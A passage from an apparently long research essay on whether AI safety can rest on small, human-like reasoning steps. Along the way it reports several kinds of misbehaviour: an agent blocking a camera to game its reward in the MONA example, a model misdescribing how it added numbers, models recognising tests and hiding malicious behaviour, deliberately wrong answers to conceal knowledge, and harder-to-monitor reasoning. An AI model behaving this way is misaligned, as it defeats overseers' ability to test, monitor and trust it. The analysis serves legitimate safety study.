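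MONA limits how far ahead rewards count, but the designer decides how large a step is. In a simple simulation called Camera Dropbox, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera is supposed to end the game after the first box, but the agent can block it with one box and then push both into the hole. Pushing in one box in 10 moves would earn 0.90 points, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 25 moves would earn 1.75. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learns to block the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and no approval, so the agent doesn't learn to do it. But if the designer treated all 25 moves as one action, MONA would not prevent this.

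Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They add that nobody knows how small this would have to be for a strongly superhuman system. Their language-model experiments had only two steps. They did not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, because it would probably reduce performance while the risks were still limited. MONA also removes only one source of bad behaviour, so a model that has picked up an unwanted goal elsewhere might still plan over many steps.

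### Steps that people can check but would never take

People can fully check some steps even when the model's reasoning is unlike theirs. If a network outputs 89 × 97 as the factorization of 8,633, anyone can verify it by multiplying, whether the network tried primes in order or used a method no person has ever thought of. For such a step, human-like thinking adds almost nothing to safety.

The loan summaries were harder to check, although they were in plain English. Either summary of the teacher's finances would look reasonable on its own, and the problem appeared only when researchers compared the two. The summary needed to carry just one extra bit of information, accept or reject, and the wording of a paragraph can encode a bit in many ways. A factorisation leaves almost no room for a hidden bit, because there is only one right answer apart from the order of the factors. A check can replace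 human-likeness when it covers everything that the step passes on, which is much easier for a pair of numbers than for a paragraph.

People can check some steps only afterwards. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have great difficulty producing such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it in advance. Ruling it out would have had no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. In business or politics, a baffling plan with excellent measured results might be brilliant, or it might have exploited a flaw in the measurement.

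MONA therefore reintroduces some human-likeness. The network can compute in any way, but training favours strategies that an overseer can recognise as good. In the strictest version, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, they instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, so the agent can learn to do things that people can evaluate but could not do themselves.

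### Concepts, motives and behaviour in new situations

How much this matters depends on what "human-like" means. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, discussed the question in a December 2025 talk responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Carlsmith summarised it, they argue that current methods will produce AI with a tangle of strange motives, that the world such an AI most wants would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could bring that world about.

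A model can resemble a person in the concepts it uses. Carlsmith thought training on human text probably makes human concepts available to models. This weakens the comparison between training and evolution, because animals had no concept of genetic fitness that could become their goal. Shared concepts make it easier to give instructions, but they don't ensure good behaviour, since a liar also needs a concept of honesty. They also don't guarantee readable reasoning. Carlsmith quoted a model that kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions" while considering whether to cheat. He thought the repetition could reasonably give the impression of an alien mind, but was unsure how to interpret it.

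Human-like motives seem less essential to him. He found it plausible that models will have alien motives and agreed that this would be disastrous in an AI with unlimited power, but he would not trust a human with that power either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the essay behind the talk, explains that developers need AI that follows instructions safely and refuses to do things such as escape their control. They do not need its long-term goals to be ones they would be happy to see pursued to the limit. Human motives could even make AI less safe, because people generally resist attempts to shut them down or change their values.

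Conjecture's plan keeps human reasoning and leaves out most human motives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explores almost the reverse. It considers a hypothetical AI that works like a brain, and treats people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for making it safe. The reasoning is that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how to program such drives.

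Carlsmith thinks the important question is how a model behaves in situations that differ from its training. He compared alien motives to the oddities of image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, but the same classifier may work well on most new pictures. Similarly, a model that behaves strangely on some inputs won't necessarily behave strangely on the inputs that matter, or try to seize power if it does.

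Developers can therefore train a model in one way, try it in new situations, and learn to predict the results. Carlsmith wanted them to avoid changing the model's abilities and its situation at the same time. He compared changing both to getting to know a simulated person well and then giving them a mind-altering drug just before an important job. He acknowledged that the approach fails if the model is deliberately misleading its testers, so developers have to rule that out by other means.

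Testing is hardest where people have no independent way of recognising a right answer. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that it is important for AI to do philosophy in a human-like way. Ought's approach has limits in philosophy, because people can follow an argument step by step and still disagree about whether it is good. They may therefore have to rely partly on the argument's similarity to careful human reasoning, where in arithmetic they would rely on checking.

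Bounded steps should make behaviour easier to predict, since a component with a narrow job mostly receives inputs like those its developers tested. The assembled system can undo this advantage by searching through many options. A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that image classifiers behave normally on new pictures partly because nobody is looking for pictures that fool them. A system that generates a million plans and keeps the one its checkers rate highest is in effect searching for plans that fool the checkers, even if no single component has that goal. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason for concern. He hoped that models could learn to reject certain actions outright, as an honest person rejects a lie, instead of searching for whichever action scores highest on honesty.

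## Whether broad knowledge and speed already make each step superhuman

A step that looks like ordinary human work may still be beyond any person if it draws on far more text than a person could read or remember. Current models process text quickly and have extensive knowledge of almost every subject. These abilities do not settle whether small steps are safe, because speed, memory and knowledge weaken different parts of the argument for small steps.

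### Reading a million tokens

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Some models offer a context window of a million tokens, which holds roughly 750,000 words. A person reading at the average rate would need about 53 hours to get through that many. Brysbaert cites earlier research showing that nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, and even at that speed it would take 12.5 hours.

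Reading time understates the difference, because people forget much of what they read. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) points out that a transformer's record of earlier words does not fade. When a passage appears twice in a text, models give the repeated words a probability close to one, while people predict them less accurately and read them more slowly than they would if they remembered the wording.

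A long input adds very little serial computation. In the 60-layer model from the earlier example of opaque serial depth, extending the context from 131,072 tokens to a million raises the depth from 5,160 to 5,340, or about 3.5%, while the human reading time rises from about 7 hours to 53. A full window therefore exceeds any limit based on ten minutes of human time or on a small set of inputs, but barely affects a limit on unread serial reasoning. If a plot needs a long chain of inferences, the larger window doesn't undermine the premise that a bounded step cannot hold one. It matters more for Christiano's worry about inputs that corrupt a worker, since it leaves much more room for such inputs.

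### Writing faster than people can check

Suppose a model does fifteen minutes of human work in ten seconds. The step contains no more thinking than if a human had done it, so a designer who limits each step by how long it would take a human can ignore how fast the model runs. But people also have to read what passes between steps, and the model completes 90 steps in the time a person takes for one. If each step ends in a 200-word message, someone reading at 238 words a minute gets through about 18 messages before the next 90 arrive.

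Agents already write faster than people read. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents 50 research problems in theoretical physics, with web search and tools for writing and running code. The table shows how much each agent wrote per problem and how long a person would take to read it at Brysbaert's average rate.

| Agent's model | Problems solved | Tokens written per problem | Reading time |
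|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 18,400 | 58 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 143,000 | 7.5 hours |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 115,200 | 6 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 460,400 | 24 hours |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 193,800 | 10 hours |

The reading times are rough, since much of this text is probably code and mathematics, which people read more slowly than prose. Most problems had a time limit of eight hours, so DeepSeek's model must have written at least three times as fast as a person reads, even including time spent waiting for programs to run. But better models don't necessarily give their overseers more to read. The most accurate agent wrote the least, and a specialist could read its work in far less time than it would take to do the calculation.

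The longer-term problem is that only one side is getting faster. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware*, a review of a century of research on human performance, found that reaction times and short-term memory have stayed about the same. It applies Amdahl's law, a result from parallel computing, to people who work with machines. If the computer's part of a job takes time T꜀ and the person's part takes Tₚ, making the computer F times as fast changes the total time by a factor of

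(T꜀/F + Tₚ) / (T꜀ + Tₚ)

If a model works for 50 minutes and a person then checks the result for 10, a model 100 times as fast cuts the total from 60 minutes to 10.5. Checking then takes 95% of the time, and improving the model further can save at most half a minute. Developers can save much more by checking less or by giving the checking to another model. Faster models therefore make it harder to maintain the premise that people, or machines they trust, can read whatever passes between steps. Developers can maintain it by making the system wait for its readers, but they then lose most of the benefit of a fast model.

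### Knowing more than any one person

According to Oh and Linzen, an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while developers train models such as Meta's Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. A person would need roughly 100,000 years to read that much text without stopping, and would forget most of it.

This makes it hard to say what "ten minutes of human work" means for a model. How much someone can do in ten minutes depends on the person, and no person has the model's range of knowledge.

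GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, gives some idea of the gap. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks AI test results, reports that specialists score about 65% in their own field and experts from other fields score 34%. Its top model in April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 91.9%. If the three subjects counted equally, a specialist taking the whole test would average about 44%. A team of three specialists, each answering the questions in their own field, would still score about 65%.

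Specialists do better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 harder questions. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) put human experts at around 90% in their own domains and the best model at 48.4% as of February 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking lists Claude Fable 5 higher, at 55.5%. A specialist could still beat either model in their own field, but would have little chance of answering most of the other questions.

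Models also fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. On a stricter measure, requiring consistent success across four closely related questions, they averaged 85.8%. The result would be about the same if errors on the four questions were independent, since 0.96⁴ is 85% and 0.98⁴ is 92%.

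A model's reasoning step can draw on superhuman knowledge and still produce worse work than a human would. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

### Guessing the next token

Models' knowledge is evident even when they predict a single token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people read passages from the web and guess each token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

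Part of the gap may come from tokens that are only fragments of words, which people are not used to predicting. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. They also suggested that models have more information about how often rare names occur. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may do better because they store more general knowledge, and adds that a good predictor may still be poor at planning. The small models in the experiment predicted text better than people do but wrote less coherently, which fits Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text is a different task from writing it.

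Later models became even less like human readers. People read predictable words faster, so researchers use a model's predictions to estimate how long people will spend on each word. Models that predicted words better used to match human reading times more closely, but in studies from around 2022 onwards such models matched them less closely. In Oh and Linzen's example, a model predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers never learned the name or have forgotten it.

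This weakens the premise that people can read what passes between steps, because two readers can understand every word of an uncoded message and still learn different amounts from it. Shlegeris and colleagues similarly concluded that researchers who study models' inner workings should expect a model to know more about a text than they do.

### Chess without search

Chess programs usually search thousands or millions of continuations before they move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The network learned to predict those estimates. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in online blitz, where each player has a few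 minutes for the whole game, but only 2,299 against other programs.

To choose a move, the network ran one forward pass for each legal move, typically 20 to 30 in total, and picked the move with the best estimate. These passes don't depend on one another, so the longest chain of computation is only slightly longer than one pass, although the total work is much greater. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a later network that ranks all the moves in one pass. It reached 2,347 on a scale on which the earlier network scored 2,299. A newer version, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), reached 2,374 with about one fifty-sixth of the earlier network's computation per move.

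*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) favors the term "master" strength for such networks, because online blitz ratings run well above ratings from games played in person. Nobody has tested these networks at the slower pace of classical chess, where people have time to think. The networks also make surprising mistakes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White could deliver checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%.

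Search still adds a great deal to a chess network's strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network rated 1,658 when it plays its first choice without searching and 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move, which takes less than five seconds. Under the standard rating formula, the version without search would score about one point in 9,600 games against the version with it. Most general-purpose models have far less skill in a single pass. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that its authors knew of no language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in language.

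The searchless networks nevertheless weaken the premise that a bounded step cannot hold much thinking, because some of the thinking can happen before the step begins. The Stockfish estimates used to train the original network took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing, or about 24 years. Training compressed part of what that search found into a network with 16 layers. Carlsmith suggests a simpler version of the same idea, that training could store a conclusion so that a model need not work it out again.

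However, chess is unusually well suited to this kind of training, because its rules never change and Ruoss and colleagues had 15.3 billion graded examples. Developers have no comparable collection of graded plans for escaping human control. One-pass skill seems more likely in hacking or persuasion, where developers can generate many attempts and score the results. This supports Roger's concern about models that succeed with good rules of thumb, but it is weaker evidence about whether a long and unfamiliar plan could fit into one pass.

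### A day's work in fifty specialisms

The physics problems offer a better comparison with longer periods of human work. Chandra and colleagues collected them from specialists, who had not published the answers, and estimated that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem required adapting equations from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions and solving them numerically. One of the researchers who did the original calculation took about a day to do this.

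GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33. Each attempt involved repeated use of tools, so this result is for a whole agent run and does not show how much fits into a single call. Saunders gave a day as the upper limit for a human worker, and a typical run is still a human-sized step by that limit. The full set of 50 exceeds human size, since Chandra and colleagues do not believe that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Every step in a system can therefore stay within a time limit while the system as a whole does work that no person could do in the time they are likely to have.

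The grading also revealed a problem for human oversight. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found that the original solutions contained subtle errors and Astra's answers were right. The specialists had chosen the problems and worked out the answers themselves, so they were better prepared than most overseers would be. Comparing two independent solutions exposed the mistakes, but an overseer will often have only the model's solution.

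These results concern problems with a definite answer. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded five models on parts of their solutions to another set of physics problems. Tools helped four of the models complete more of the problems that changed the conditions of a published result, but the solutions still had conceptual errors and missing arguments. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, agents are not good at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. A model pursuing a hidden objective over a long period would also need to revise its plans when they failed, so superhuman calculation is weak evidence that it could carry out such a plot.

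### A person with a library

A model's broad knowledge may be less alarming than it sounds. Someone who looks up an answer in a library does not acquire a new objective by doing so, and a model's knowledge could work in the same way. Broad knowledge can also make a system of small steps safer by reducing mistakes that come from missing context. In the coin problem, for example, a coordinator who already knew the method might have noticed that 4 was the wrong answer for two heads in a row.

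But using a library takes time and can leave a record. A person can read about 3,600 words in fifteen minutes and has to know which book to open, and an overseer can keep a list of the books they borrowed. A model can recall a fact within a forward pass without writing anything down, even if a developer takes away its search tool. Astra still solved 46 of the physics problems without web search. Many of them rely on detailed formulas from the literature, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of it.

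Recall also makes it harder to hide a task's purpose. A model that has seen the coin problem in many textbooks may recognise it from the two equations alone. If workers can reconstruct what the designer withheld from each step, this casts doubt on the premise that the assembled system does not recreate it, even when every message contains only the permitted information.

In a worse case, this knowledge could help a model distinguish a test from a real opportunity, which Carlsmith considered one of the harder parts of scheming. Suppose developers invent a bank transfer to see whether a model will steal money, and accidentally date it to a local public holiday. A person with a library would have to suspect something and look up the date, but a model might already know that the bank was closed. It could then avoid the trap with less connected thinking, which weakens the premise that pursuing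 a hidden objective takes a good deal of it.

Neither exam scores nor physics results show how often models combine facts in this way. If developers don't remove the relevant knowledge from the training data, they can at least test how much a restricted input conceals by giving a model the fragment a worker would receive and asking what larger task it probably came from. A correct answer shows that the restriction conceals less than the designer intended. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the restriction works, because a model could deliberately answer wrongly to hide its knowledge.

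## Whether models compute their steps as people do

A model's reasoning step can exceed any person's in knowledge or speed and still work roughly as human thinking does. Conjecture's proposal for cognitive emulation depends on builders being able to establish this similarity. Researchers have looked for the similarity by tracing how an answer forms inside a network and by comparing a model's choices, mistakes and hesitations with people's.

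### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons often seem to have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a second model that approximates the first using 30 million units called features, many of which people can label. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They then tested parts of the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

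To add 36 and 59, the model follows two routes at once. One route estimates the answer as roughly 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other works out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5, without carrying a 1.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The same features were active as before, so the explanation was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while learning to calculate them by whatever method gradient descent found.

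Parts of the method are familiar, since many people have memorised the one-digit sums and anyone can estimate. But the model also uses these parts where a person would not. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where a person would probably look the year up. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

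Other networks add in even stranger ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices much as one turns the hands of a clock. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes an addition module that solves several small problems in parallel, representing each remainder as a position on a circle. For 6 + 8, it adds the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, among others, and gets 0, 4 and 4. The remainder for 10 gives the last digit, but the module needs more information to tell 14 from 24.

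In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is denying that a model is competent because its method differs from a human one. The warning is fair when judging competence, since 95 is the right answer however the model reached it. But a designer of bounded steps also wants to know when the method will fail, and someone who believed the model's claim that it adds by carrying would check the wrong sums for mistakes.

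### Thoughts the model does not write down

In some of the same team's other cases, the model's computation looks more like a person's. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". Features for Texas became active before it answered, although "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced these features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore took two steps within one forward pass, like the model that works out the free seats in the hall without writing 408. It also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin in parallel with the two steps.

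The researchers also found that the model planned rhymes in advance. Asked to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and they influenced words in the middle of that line. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

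Poets also choose a rhyme and write towards it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems examined, either because their method missed the rest or because the model does not always plan. The plan also covers only a single line of verse, so it shows that a model can choose words to reach an unwritten aim, but not that it can plan a plot.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) extended this work in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Applied to the middle layers, it gives a short list of words that the model is ready to use but may never write. For example, when the model read code with a bug,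 the lens showed that the model had detected it.

These patterns make up a small part of the model's activity, but suppressing them made the model struggle with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. It could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace theory of the brain, in which many specialised processes run outside awareness and a few contents at a time enter a shared workspace, where a person can report and reason with them.

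The model's workspace resembles the brain's more in function than in construction. The brain's workspace depends on loops that return signals to earlier areas, while the model's operates within a single pass in one direction. The model also lacks clearly separate processors competing for entry. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, examined the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They describe several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, which changed its report partly in response to their queries.

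For safety, the contents of the workspace may matter more than its resemblance to the brain's. During some tests of the model's conduct, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing those patterns could bring out new malicious behaviour. Carlsmith's schemer must, among other things, recognise tests, and here a model did so without writing anything. The lens catches only part of such thinking, because it is limited to concepts that correspond to a single token and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that reveals intermediate steps more reliably, though they call the result preliminary.

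### What a shared mistake can show

Tracing a computation requires access to the network and a lot of work, so most comparisons between models and people rely on behaviour. Some behaviour reveals more about method than others. A correct sum, for example, reveals almost nothing, because the schoolbook method, the two routes, a memorised table and a calculator all give 95.

A mistake is more informative, though one mistake may not be enough. A child who forgets to carry will answer 85. A model that estimates the sum at 88 instead of 92 will also answer 85, because that is the nearest number to its estimate that ends in 5. To tell them apart, a tester can set a sum that needs no carrying, such as 32 + 47. The forgetful child gets 79, but a model with a poor estimate may still answer 69 or 89. A pattern of mistakes over many well-chosen problems is much better evidence than a single mistake that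 people and models share.

Psychologists have long used response times to work out what steps a person takes. People take longer, for example, over sums that involve carrying. An ordinary transformer runs the same layers for every token, so a one-token answer takes about as long for a hard sum as for an easy one. Researchers can use the model's uncertainty instead of its response time, but uncertainty and human response times may rise on the same problems for different reasons.

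A mistake that no person would make is strong evidence that a model doesn't compute a step as people do. For example, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", then asked who composed Abyssal Melodies. The models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name. People often recall a fact more slowly in reverse, but someone who had learned this one well would not have to guess. The same models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the difference from people lay in how the models stored what they had learned, and a test of reasoning from supplied text would have missed it.

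### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is an ambitious attempt to match human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) say in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* that it can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict those choices. The training added only 0.15% to the model's parameters and took about five days on a single processor.

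For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and predicted the choices of the rest. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56. Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also did better than the other models when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a task with two.

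However, predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person, because the model is given everything the person has done so far. If someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time without learning anything about why the person switches. If that model plays the game itself, it will never switch.

Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play some games by itself. In one of them, the two-step task, a player chooses between two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet, which may have treasure. If a ship goes to the other ship's planet and finds treasure there, a player who understands the flights should switch ships next time. Many people instead repeat whichever choice was just rewarded. Centaur's simulated players showed the same spread as the human players, from pure planners to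 pure repeaters, with mixtures in between.

The model shares this human weakness, although it was trained on data from people who have it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts the match but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by planning ahead. Centaur might still plan, because training can produce a mechanism that nobody built explicitly, as it did for adding last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Finding out would require tracing Centaur's computation on this task.

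In a separate, less favourable evaluation, Musslick (2025) had Centaur both predict people's behaviour and generate its own on three tasks, including one in which the better option changes without warning and people take several trials to notice. Centaur predicted people well, but the behaviour it generated differed systematically from theirs.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur's limits more directly and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). People commonly manage about seven. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics also objected to Centaur's superhuman reaction times.

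The training data help to explain the first result. An example in the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), comes from a memory experiment in which people saw six letters and then judged whether another letter had been among them. The participant in the example got five of the first ten answers wrong. Centaur could learn from such records how often people make mistakes in that task, but the letters stayed in its input, so it did not need to develop a memory like a person's. When Bowers gave it a different memory test, the results showed that it lacked one.

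The Nature paper partly addresses reaction times. People take longer to respond when they are more uncertain, so Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty to predict nearly four million response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% using Llama's uncertainty and 77% using the psychologists' models. These percentages include differences between people that the statistical model fits separately, so the gaps between the percentages are more informative than the totals. Centaur's uncertainty therefore helps predict how long people take, but this doesn't show that Centaur does more computation on the choices that take people longer. The digit test still counts against the claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment, and the paper doesn't rebut it.

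*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more basically that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced them. Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur predicts human responses in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, so it has learned something particular to people. The objection still stands, because Centaur might well have learned the agent's responses if they had trained it on those instead. Researchers can use Centaur to find out what a theory of the mind has to explain, which is the use Binz and colleagues emphasise, without assuming that it works like a mind.

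### Maia, an imitation of ordinary chess players

Chess offers a cleaner test, because players have ratings and every move is recorded. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained on games from the website Lichess. There is one network for each rating level from 1100, roughly a casual player, to 1900, a strong amateur. Each learned from 12 million games to predict the move a player at its level would make. The networks don't search ahead, so each move takes a single forward pass.

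Maia matched people's moves about half the time, more often than programs built to play well. Each version also best predicted the moves of players near its own level, so it had learned what is typical of that level, such as a rating of 1100, and not just what people in general do. This is close to what Conjecture wanted from a human-like chess machine.

Maia's developers note, though, that each version plays better than the players it learned from, so it is an imperfect imitation of a person with limited ability. If 60% of players at some level find a sound move in a position, and the other 40% make ten different blunders, a network that picks the most likely move will always play the sound one. That is the best single prediction, but over a whole game it produces a player who almost never blunders. The same could happen with any step that a model learns from many people.

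Picking moves at random, in proportion to their predicted frequency, would restore the blunders, but probably not the consistency of one person's mistakes. Someone who has overlooked a bishop on one move is likely to overlook it on the next. When a network's moves are drawn separately, one may take the bishop into account, the next may not, and the one after that may do so again. Tang and colleagues addressed a related inconsistency in *Maia-2* (2024). The nine original networks had been trained separately, so their predictions for neighbouring skill levels did not always fit together. *Maia-2* uses a single network for all levels.

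Imitation without search also works less well for strong players, who calculate. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, describes a program called Allie that predicts how long a person would think in each position and searches for longer where people would. Against opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average, a much closer match than the researchers got without search. Allie matches human thinking times in a way that Centaur does not, because it does more computation on harder moves. But it still searches as a computer does, examining far more continuations than a grandmaster would.

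### Certifying that a step is human in kind

None of this behaviour would be enough for Conjecture, which wanted assurance that nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. That assurance would have to cover everything the network does, whereas the successes of interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, concern particular cases. Lindsey and colleagues call their findings existence proofs. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Finding that the model reached the answer "Austin" through the intermediate step "Texas", for example, did not rule out other routes, and the model also had a second route to the same answer.

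The method causes some of the gaps. The second model does not reproduce the first exactly, so every map includes errors that nobody can interpret. The maps also leave out how the model computes which earlier words to attend to. In one of the team's examples, where the model names the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial interaction went through that mechanism and did not appear on the map.

Researchers can also find structure that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to human emotions, because the statistics had not allowed for the number of comparisons. Common interpretability methods can likewise give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Swapping Texas for California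 and getting Sacramento is a much stricter test than reading a label off a feature, because it checks a prediction of a specific new answer. But Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal methods can mislead, and want researchers to test each explanation against definite alternatives.

Anthropic's team has since moved away from seeking a complete description of a model's mechanisms, which Jack Lindsey writes has proved difficult in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team now favours work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes the work more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that turn internal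 activity into text have made better progress than the search for a complete description. Anthropic uses them in its monitors but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Cammarata thinks the original aim may still be within reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Neurons respond in two directions, and his preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B counts each direction separately. He estimates that about 90% of these directions have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

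If he is right, people may be able to understand far more of each step than they can now, but the steps might be nothing like their own. Goodfire's circles, for example, are quite legible, but schoolchildren don't add that way. Legibility would still serve much of Conjecture's purpose, because a builder who understood a nonhuman method could work out where it fails. Until then, Lindsey's monitors can check a step for particular thoughts, such as the model's recognition that it is being tested, but developers have no way to certify that the whole step is human in kind.

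## Whether a step's size can be measured in human time

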